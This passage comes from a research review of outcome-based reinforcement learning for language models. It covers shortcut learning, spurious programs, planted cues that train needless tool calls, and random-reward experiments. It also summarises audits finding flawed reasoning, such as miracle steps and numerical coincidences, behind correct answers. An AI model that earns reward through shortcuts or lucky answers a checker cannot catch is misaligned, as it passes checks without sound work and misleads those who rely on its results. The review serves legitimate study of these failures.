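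β also depends on the task. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues note that lucky answers are a particular problem on hard mathematics questions with simple answers, which a model can guess after a few attempts. They consider guessing much less likely in programming, where the code has to run. Rad and colleagues are less confident about programming, because unit tests often cover only a few cases and let wrong programs through.

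On easy questions, β may be high simply because Wen and colleagues count an incomplete derivation as unsound, and a model that skips steps on an easy problem will usually still get it right. If α is 0.9, β is 0.85 and 10% of derivations are again sound, the expected advantages shrink to +0.13 for sound derivations and −0.01 for unsound ones. Training then puts very little pressure on the model to write complete arguments.

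The proof does not depend on what "sound" means. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why responses get longer during training. The proof can also compare responses that use a shortcut with responses that don't. If the shortcut passes 95% of the time and everything else passes 90%, the same algebra shows that the shortcut will spread. The theorem is about pass rates, so it predicts an advantage for sound reasoning only where the problems and the check make sound reasoning pass more often.

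### The case that simple shortcuts win

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, start from data on which that is not so. In their causal model, each problem contains a reasoning feature C, the logical structure needed to derive the answer, and a shortcut feature S, such as sentence length or a choice of variable names, that goes with the right answer only in the training data. They make two main assumptions:

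- **Screening.** In training, once S is known, C gives no further information about the reward.
- **Complexity.** S is far easier to learn than C, in the sense that a model needs far fewer examples to learn it.

The information-theoretic part treats training as a form of compression. The model's internal representation Z should carry as much information as possible about the reward R and as little as possible about the problem X. In symbols, training minimises

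−I(Z; R) + λ · I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and λ is the weight on compression. Under the screening assumption, a representation built from S alone predicts the reward as well as one that also includes C. Under the complexity assumption, it is also easier to learn. Such a representation carries no information about C beyond what S already reveals.

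This proves that a shortcut solution with full reward exists, but it shows less convincingly that training will find it. Chen and colleagues describe the compression formula as a conceptual stand-in for the real training loss. They infer the preference for S from the general tendency of gradient-based training to learn easy features first, rather than deriving it from GRPO's updates. They also acknowledge that the preference may weaken if the shortcut is hard to learn or the sound method is simple.

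Their second result is a lower bound on the error of a model that relies on the shortcut:

error on new problems ≥ (1 − η) · δ

Here η is the share of new problems on which the shortcut agrees with sound reasoning, and δ is a lower limit on the average loss on the rest. For a model that always cancels digits, η over the 360 fractions is 4/360. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, the error is at least 98.9%. The bound does not include the number of training examples, so a million copies of the four lucky fractions would leave η unchanged, whereas Wen and colleagues' theorem might suggest that more training should help. But the bound assumes a model that already depends entirely on the shortcut, so it measures the loss from that dependence, not how often training causes it.

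In an experiment only loosely connected to coincidence, Chen and colleagues also rewrote 472 mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. An outcome-trained Qwen2.5-7B got 79.2% of the original problems right but only 43.6% of the rewritten ones, often because it restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. Accuracy fell much less in a version trained with checks on each step. The "shortcut" here is the standard order of operations, which is correct for every ordinary problem and which the model had learned before reinforcement learning began. Comparing the two kinds of training doesn't show whether outcome training made the habit stronger than it was in the original model.

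### How far the theories conflict

The two theories mostly describe different data. If a shortcut earns as much reward as sound reasoning, as the screening assumption implies, then α and β are equal for that shortcut and the theorem gives neither method an advantage. The result then depends on starting probabilities and chance, as in the bandit proofs, and on which method is easier to learn. A training set of only the four lucky fractions fits Chen and colleagues' assumption. Adding enough fractions like 13/34 violates it, and the theorem then favours reducing fractions properly. The theories also differ in scope, since Wen and colleagues guarantee an improvement only on the training prompts, while Chen and colleagues' bound is about new ones.

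They come closer to disagreeing about shortcuts that pass almost as often as sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning passes 90% of the time, a shortcut 85% and everything else 10%. Sound reasoning should eventually win, but it leads the shortcut by 5 percentage points and the other methods by 80, so the pressure against the shortcut is a sixteenth as strong. A training run of ordinary length may remove the other methods but end while the shortcut is still common, which is close to what Chen and colleagues predict.

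They also assume different starting points. Chen and colleagues define how hard a feature is to learn for a model with random initial parameters. Reinforcement learning on language models starts after pre-training, and Wen and colleagues' argument depends on what the model has already learned. A method that would be very hard to learn from scratch may already be common in the model's rollouts. Pre-training can also make a shortcut common, so the different starting point weakens the complexity assumption but doesn't reverse it.

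A third proof supports the view that whether outcome training favours sound reasoning depends on the training data. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which a model sees two chains of linked points and must name the end of the chain that contains a given point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no Transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in a single step, so no quick shortcut earns full reward. The check does not penalise wandering back and forth along the chain, which can still earn nearly full reward. Even so, they prove that outcome training leads a simplified one-layer Transformer to walk straight along the chain if it starts with a slight preference for moving forward and enough training problems begin near the end of a chain.

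Without those easy problems, the policy barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. This is because an untrained model often jumps to a distant point instead of following a link, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. On a long chain nearly every rollout contains a jump, so passing is close to a coin toss and barely depends on whether the individual steps were sound. On a short chain many rollouts contain no jump, and those that move forward pass more often.

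Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on the hardest level, the model solved 52.9% of test problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mixture of all 15 levels, and still solved 91.6% after training on only the ten easiest.

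## Experiments where the coincidence is known

It is often hard to tell whether a model succeeded by coincidence, but in some experiments it is clear, either because the task defines exactly which strategy is correct or because the researchers planted a misleading correlation. The oldest of these experiments predate RLVR by several years.

### Programs that are right by accident

Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a program that carries out its meaning. Having experts write the correct programs for training is expensive, so researchers often supply only the correct output and reward any program that produces it. A program that produces the correct output without capturing the sentence's meaning is called spurious.

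*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) studied spurious programs in puzzles where five successive sentences describe changes to a small world. In one example, a sentence tells a man in a yellow hat to move to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program finds the man by his hat and the woman by her shirt. A spurious program moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1, which happens to give the same result. A model that learns from this success will associate the words "yellow hat" with red shirts. On average, at least 1,600 programs per training example reached the right final state, and almost all of them were spurious.

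Guu and colleagues explain why training can favour the wrong program even when both programs earn the same reward. The expected reward on an example is

expected reward = sum over all programs of (reward × probability)

The gradient of this sum pushes up each rewarded program with a weight equal to its current probability. Suppose a spurious program has a probability of 0.20 and the correct one 0.01. Both receive a reward of 1, but the spurious program gets 20 times the weight, or 95% of the total upward push. In the simplified bandit model, where each option has its own adjustable score, this advantage grows during training. If all the failing programs count as one option, by the time 90% of attempts pass, the spurious program's probability has risen to about 0.89 and the correct one's has fallen to 0.008.

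The other difficulty is exploration, since a model learns only from programs it tries. With the same starting probabilities, a group of eight samples includes the spurious program 83% of the time and the correct one 8% of the time. If an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the possible choices at each step, longer programs also start out less likely, because each additional choice lowers a program's probability. In Guu and colleagues' illustration, the longer program starts out about 100 times less likely than a short spurious one.

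Other training examples work against both effects. Many sentences mention a yellow hat, and their correct programs all interpret the phrase in the same way, while the spurious programs follow no consistent pattern. Updates from spurious programs may therefore cancel out, while those from correct programs add up. Guu and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that the correct program may still never catch up.

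Their remedy changes both the weights and the search. They start from maximum marginal likelihood, a training method that weights each rewarded program by its share of the total probability of all rewarded programs. They then raise these weights to a power β and rescale them to sum to 1. The weights are unchanged at β = 1, and every rewarded program gets the same weight at β = 0.

| Weighting | Spurious program (probability 0.20) | Correct program (probability 0.01) |
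|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

They modify beam search, which builds programs step by step and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs. Their version sometimes keeps a random continuation instead of the most probable one, so an unlikely program has a better chance of being completed and earning a reward.

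The combined method helped in two of the three puzzle worlds. In the world of people in hats and shirts, it solved 46.2% of the test puzzles, against 33.9% for standard reinforcement learning and 32.5% for marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search. In a world of coloured liquids, the corresponding figures were 52.9%, 44.6% and 47.3%. In a world of geometric shapes, where a program can refer to an object only by its position, the combined method (37.1%) did no better than reinforcement learning (37.3%). With the search held fixed, moving from β = 1 to equal weighting (β = 0) raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in the world of people but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in the world of shapes. Equal weighting doesn't separate good programs from bad ones, because it also raises the probability of unlikely spurious programs.

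In one training example, marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search put a probability of 0.887 on a single spurious program, which picked out a person by position. The combined method spread its probability over several rewarded programs, including correct ones, and gave none of them more than 0.122. On test puzzles, the model trained with marginal likelihood referred to people only by position and ignored their clothes. Its policy had become nearly certain of a strategy that worked by coincidence, in the sense of choosing it almost every time. The model never reported a probability of being right, so the 0.887 doesn't measure stated confidence. The result also comes from a small network trained from random initial parameters with a method closely related to reinforcement learning. Pretraining gives a language model a good representation of what "yellow hat" means, which should make the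 correct program much more likely from the start.

### One sentence, four images

Spurious programs are an even bigger problem when the output is only "true" or "false", because a program that gives random verdicts is right half the time. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, faced this in a task where a program decides whether a sentence correctly describes an image. Each sentence in their dataset came with four images, so they rewarded a program only if its verdict was right for all four. This reduces a random program's chance of passing from 1/2 to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, while a correct program still passes every time. The gap in pass rates between correct and random programs grows from 0.5 to about 0.94, and Wen and colleagues' theorem depends on this gap.

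The 1/16 figure applies to programs whose outputs on the four images are independent, which is not true of most spurious programs. For a sentence about a small yellow item that touches no wall, a program that looks for any yellow item will often agree with the correct program on all four images. A program that ignores the image and always returns "true" passes whenever the sentence is true of all four. Extra images help only if the spurious program and the correct one give different outputs on at least one of them, just as 13/34 exposes the error of cancelling digits and another copy of 16/64 does not. Panupong Pasupat and Percy Liang had applied the same principle in 2016, when they used randomly rearranged Wikipedia tables to eliminate spurious programs.

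Training still failed with the four-image check alone. Goldman and colleagues attribute the failure to both the remaining spurious programs and the difficulty of finding a correct one. A stricter check makes rewards more informative but also rarer.

They then pooled evidence across sentences. Their software replaced specific words with categories, so that a sentence about exactly three yellow squares and another about at least two blue circles became instances of one template. It recorded the average reward each abstract program had earned across all the sentences that shared a template. A program that worked for one sentence by coincidence would usually have a low average, and the search gave priority to programs with high averages. Many sentences shared templates, with around 200 templates covering roughly half of the 3,163 training sentences. Goldman and colleagues also wrote programs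 by hand for 106 templates and used them to generate training examples. The full system reached 82.5% accuracy, 14.7 points above the best earlier result. The pooling was designed to make coincidental successes cancel out, which Guu and colleagues hoped would happen by itself. It required the designers to know in advance which sentences should be treated alike.

### A cue that triggers needless searches

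The classic example of a coincidence planted in a reinforcement learning agent's training comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but they were heading for the place where the coin had been in training.

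*Spurious Tool Use* extended this design to language models in September 2026. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 questions, half of them factual and half mathematical. The model could call a web search tool, which helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which helps with the mathematical ones. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one kind and to none of the other. Three of the cues suggested searching: a label resembling web-index metadata, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. Three others suggested programming: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and a "code" tag. None of the cues contained information about whether a question needed a tool.

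The test compared otherwise identical questions with and without the cue, so if a model searches more often on a mathematics problem when the cue is present, the cue must be the cause. The table gives the share of problems on which the models made a search call, after training with the search cues on the factual questions. The mathematical training questions came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that training did not use.

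| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest increase was 39.2 points. Before training, the model made a search call on at most 0.4% of these problems, with or without a cue. After training on the same questions without any cue, it made one on at most 3.9%. The cue therefore gained its effect during training.

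An outcome reward would do little to correct the habit, because the model could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. With the web-index label, it searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems but got 83.0% of them right, compared with 84.4% without the label. No mathematics question carried the cue in training, so the model never saw a case where the shortcut was unhelpful. When the researchers added such cases, they found the threshold between 70% and 80% described earlier, though each setting had only one training run.

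The programming cues had no comparable effect. After training with these cues on the mathematics questions, the model did not use Python noticeably more on factual questions with a cue, beyond differences that also appeared without cue training. The researchers attribute this to the model having become good at using search but not Python, which left no successful behaviour for the programming cues to become associated with. Accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75% in 30 training steps, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

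The programming cues might instead have been weaker, so the researchers tested this by swapping the cues. With search cues on the mathematics questions, the model still showed no cue-driven Python use. With programming cues on the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, the cue raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. So a useful tool was not enough, and the cue also had to suggest that tool. The competence explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two tools that also differ in other ways. In a different setting, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checkers, similarly concludes that a policy too weak to produce the behaviour that fools a checker cannot learn to exploit that checker.

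The runs with swapped cues are the study's most informative evidence on superstition. In those runs, the header of a notebook cell always appeared with factual questions, as the web-index label had, but the model barely connected it with searching. Thirty steps of training readily strengthened an association that already made sense from the model's earlier training, but mostly failed to create an arbitrary one. Longer training might have created it.

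To prevent the habit, the researchers added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary to answer the question, and every unnecessary call cost 0.5:

total reward = 1 or 0 for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A correct answer with one needless search therefore earned 0.5, and one with two earned nothing. With this reward, search calls on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less for all three search cues, and accuracy did not fall. Because the penalty was in place from the start of training, the experiment shows that it can prevent the habit from forming, but not whether it can remove an existing one. The tests also used mathematics problems, which never require a search, so a model that had learned to search less in general would have done equally well.

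The study measured the model's choices, specifically its tool calls. It shows that outcome training made the model much more likely to take a useless action when a cue was present, but the researchers did not ask the model how confident it was that a search would help.

### Rewards assigned at random

A more extreme test removes the connection between reward and behaviour, as in Skinner's pigeon experiment. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO, giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. For comparison, they trained other copies with rewards either for correct answers, for any answer in the required format, or only for answers that matched a popular wrong answer.

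Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, began with 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, random rewards by 21.4, and format rewards by 13.8.

Random rewards did not affect language models in general the way they affected Qwen2.5-Math-7B. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct needed correct rewards or rewards based on a majority vote of its own answers to improve, and some of the uninformative rewards made it worse.

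Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers with code were right much more often than those without. Some other models also wrote code, but their answers with code were less accurate than those without.

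| Model before training | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Random rewards gradually raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to 95.6%. Further experiments suggest that the code was responsible for part of the gain in accuracy. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening sentence lowered accuracy by 19.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6 points in Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to answers without code, that reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for wrong answers still helped under the same restriction, so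 other habits must matter too. One may be avoiding repetition, since a reward for non-repetitive answers also improved the model.

This leaves open how random rewards can favour any habit. Most of the rewarded answers used code, but so did most of the penalised ones, so the frequency of code among rewarded answers is not enough to explain the effect. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, and when the rewards are random, every rollout has an expected advantage of zero.

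Shao and colleagues propose that the clipping rule breaks this balance in favour of tokens that were already likely. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its old value, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Once it has fallen more than 20% below, GRPO applies only upward pushes. For a token that started at a probability of 0.02, the band between these limits runs from 0.016 to 0.024, and the policy can easily leave it in either direction. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token can leave the band only at the bottom, where clipping helps to push it back up.

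The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. With clipping, the average probability of the model's chosen tokens rose during random-reward training, and the model used code more often. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not improve reliably. Accuracy still rose or fell by large amounts in individual runs, depending on the random seed, much as we would expect from neutral drift. Two of the three ways of disabling clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could by itself have weakened the effect.

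Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards lowers policy entropy, but found that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve results. *Checking the Checkers* reports that they calculate the clipping bias to be too small to carry a learning signal and that they find gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Their alternative explanation is that a model that is already strong produces few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce one.

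### Memorised problems and weak baselines

Two other replies question whether the gains on MATH-500 reflect better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pre-training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and had them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

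Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's accuracy. Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' release, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

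*Exploration vs Exploitation* defends a wider explanation by noting that none of the sources of its training problems appear in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This answers only half of the objection, because a model that has memorised the test problems can score higher when training makes recall more likely, even if every reinforcement learning problem is new to it.

The baseline is the other weak point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that most of them understate how well the models performed before training. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly evaluated untrained one. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds each question, sharply lowers the score of the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model, which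 was not pre-trained on such templates. Much of this model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning therefore comes from adapting to the template.

Shao and colleagues measured improvement from a low baseline. When they replaced the usual instructions with meaningless placeholder Latin, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. Training on random rewards raised it to 70.8%, so changing the prompt alone produced most of that improvement. Other randomly picked prompts did not always help.

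These objections weaken the claim that random rewards improve reasoning. The abstract of the revised *Spurious Rewards* now avoids that claim too, and says that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The objections matter less for the finding relevant here, which is that random rewards changed the model's behaviour. Shao and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the rewards did have an effect, whether the model wrote more code, followed the template more often or recalled more answers.

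### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use rewards that carry no information about which answers are correct to measure what a model could already nearly do, since any gain from such rewards must depend on that existing ability. They prove formally that the rewards carry no information about correctness if they are independent of the question, the answer and the history of training. Under that condition, replacing the answer key with a different one would leave the whole distribution of training runs unchanged.

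They trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training with either random or correct rewards, mostly on newly generated arithmetic problems. The version saved after 34 billion tokens gained about half a point of accuracy from either reward. At the end of the main pre-training phase, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly into the next phase, which used more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

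Four of the eight runs behind that average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four accounted for little of the gain. Across the 12 versions that Mao and colleagues tested from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. The results therefore conflict less with those of Wu and colleagues than they first appear to. Both groups found that random rewards on new arithmetic problems have erratic effects, but Mao and colleagues ran enough copies to see that some of the effects are large and positive, and memorised test problems cannot explain those.

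In another experiment, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the rollouts it trained on. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from just after the start of the next phase, on the same stored sets of rollouts with the same random rewards. They did 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the rollouts | Version that learned from them | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
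|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more with either set of rollouts. Chen et al.'s explanation concerns how many wrong answers happen to get rewarded. That number was the same for both learners, so it can't account for the difference between them. The difference looks larger in the best runs than in the averages because picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy favors lucky runs.

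Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Under random rewards, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The successful run had no valid training problems and no informative rewards, so the model can hardly have learned new mathematics. Mao and colleagues allow that the mechanism may be superficial, for example a better way of producing answers the model could already work out.

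### Old habits or new superstitions

Most of the evidence suggests that random rewards strengthen habits a model already had, rather than create new ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code and wrote more of it after training, a change of prompt could produce most of the same improvement, and models without a suitable habit gained little. Skinner thought that accidental rewards created rituals in his pigeons, and that different birds acquired different ones. If language models learned this way, copies of one model trained on different random rewards would develop different, useless habits. The evidence is closer to the later interpretation of the pigeon experiments, in which the birds fell back on behaviour typical of their species.

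Chance still seems to determine whether a run strengthens a useful or harmful habit. Identical copies of OLMo-2 had very different results after training on different random rewards, and the average effect was negative for some versions of the model.

These experiments could also have missed a real superstition. Mao and colleagues measured only accuracy, and Shao and colleagues measured accuracy and a few habits they had reason to look for. A quirk that doesn't affect the answer, such as always checking a result in the same pointless way, would not show up in either set of measurements. To find one, researchers would need to train many copies of a model on different random rewards and search systematically for behaviour that differs between them.

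Random rewards appear to make a policy more certain in one sense. With clipping, token probabilities rose and entropy fell, even though the rewards contained no evidence that the chosen behaviour was good. The studies did not test whether the models also stated higher confidence in their answers. Like random rewards, correct rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code at first, but the share of answers with code gradually declined as the model's reasoning in plain language became more accurate.

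## Audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

When researchers plant a coincidence, they know what to look for. In ordinary training on mathematics problems, they have to read the solutions that earned full reward and decide which ones used sound reasoning. Most of these audits have a second language model read the solutions, because there are too many for people to check.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer by coincidence. In the problem, from the 2024 AIME, Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to a set A. His list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of A's elements. A number a is the largest element of 2^(a−1) sets, so A must be {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which adds up to 55. The model used a wrong formula, 2^(a−1) − 1, and tried the numbers from 1 to n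 for each n up to 11 without getting 2,024. It then added up the numbers from 1 to 10 anyway, which also gives 55, so a check on the final answer would pass this solution.

### How common flawed positives are

Ding and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B attempt problems from DAPO-Math, a training set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They then used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in the rollouts with correct answers. It found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of those rollouts, depending on which model had produced them.

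These figures are for models before the outcome training in question. Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems. Its accuracy rose steadily during training, while the share of its correct rollouts that were flawed stayed around 30%.

Correct answers are more likely to rest on unreliable reasoning when they are easy to guess. Ding and colleagues manually checked 20 correct answers per benchmark from a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on outcomes. They found unreliable reasoning in four answers on AIME 2024, one on AIME 2025, and ten on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

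They think flawed positives help early in training and hinder it later. When a model cannot yet solve a problem properly, its only correct answers may come from flawed solutions. In that case, a stricter check would fail every rollout and leave GRPO nothing to reinforce. Once the model can also solve the problem soundly, equal rewards for both kinds of solution do not directly favor the sound one.

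They sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning, and found that flawed positives were most common on the problems it rarely solved. This compares different problems at one moment, so it may only show that harder problems lead to more bad reasoning. They also did a trial run in which flawed positives counted as failures. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended higher than with the ordinary reward. This result fits their account better, but they measured accuracy and did not track whether the model came to rely on any particular flawed method.

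### Six kinds of flawed positive

Flaws in reasoning range from a missing caveat to a wild guess. To classify them, Mang and colleagues had four annotators examine an outcome-trained Qwen3-4B's solutions to 170 competition problems, four solutions per problem. They identified six types of flaw, and a single solution can have several.

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and x turns out to be 2 |
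| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Overgeneralisation from a few cases | 21 | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 on the next line |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that an unknown function is linear, and it is |
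| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

Of the 131 labels, 43 (about a third) are for numerical coincidences or miracle steps, the errors closest to luck. Dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero is a lapse in rigour, but the method still works on most other problems. Unverified assumptions are harder to classify. Competition problems tend to have neat answers, so assuming a simple or symmetrical case often gives the right answer, which makes it more like a shortcut than a fluke.

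In a related check, annotators judged the reasoning to be flawed in 152 (38%) of the outcome-trained model's 403 correct answers. If a third of those were coincidences or miracle steps, about one in eight correct answers came from something close to luck. This estimate is rough because the two tallies may not cover exactly the same solutions.

### Answers without a derivation

To investigate where the right answer comes from when a model produces a miracle step, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no reasoning, and used beam search to list its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was on the list for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was on the list for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had other types of flaw.

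Mang and colleagues consider four explanations:

- **The problems are easy.** They think this unlikely, because the model solves fewer than 20% of competition problems such as those in AIME at the first attempt, even with reasoning.
- **The answers are easy to guess.** AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions, had comparable results.
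- **The model estimates.** It may use features of the question to narrow the range without doing the derivation.
- **The model remembers.** It may have seen the problem and its answer during pre-training.

They favour memory as a significant contributor but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. One of their examples suggests that estimation matters too. The AIME problem whose answer is 809 asks how many starting positions, out of 2,024, let the second player win a game with tokens. The model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 1518, which are very nearly a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024. The correct answer is about two fifths. A model that remembered the answer would not need to try these fractions.

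An outcome reward reinforces both, even though a remembered answer is useless on any other problem and skill at estimating proportions has some value elsewhere. The test doesn't measure how much training strengthened either one, because Mang and colleagues compared types of flaw in a trained model rather than comparing the same model before and after training.

### Stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions chosen to provoke flawed positives. Their small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%).

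The questions were unusually tricky, so these rates can't be generalized to the models' mathematics as a whole. The annotators also noted that o4-mini's solutions were often too brief to assess fully, which may have inflated its rate. Some of the flaws were more gaps in proof than luck. For example, on a problem about a triangular array of numbers, Gemini and Claude noticed that a quantity took the same value at positions 1 and 21 and stated, correctly but without proof, that it was periodic.

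Newer figures from unselected questions are lower if only serious flaws are counted. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of language models to examine solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, which answered 80% of the AIME 2026 problems correctly. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects in each solution with a correct answer. An average of 0.17 were fatal to the argument, so at most 17% of these solutions had a fatal defect. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal.

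Rates of flawed reasoning are much higher for small models scored by a stricter standard. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) rated 10,734 solutions by three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted reasoning that scored below 0.8 as flawed. Between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. The average was 55% even on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The rate of flawed reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the task and the threshold.

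### Sound reasoning grows too

Outcome training may still improve reasoning. Wen and colleagues measured whether sound reasoning becomes more common relative to correct answers reached by luck, as their theorem predicts.

They began with a weakness of Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K rollouts has a correct answer. Someone who guessed AIME answers at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right number at least once on 64% of the problems. When K is large, Pass@K can thus give a model a lot of credit for luck. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one rollout with both a correct answer and sound reasoning (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning). If D of G rollouts meet both conditions, then

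CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the other G − D rollouts) ÷ (ways to choose K of all G)

Suppose four of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, but only one of those four uses sound reasoning. Pass@2 is then 1 − 6/28 ≈ 0.79, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28 = 0.25.

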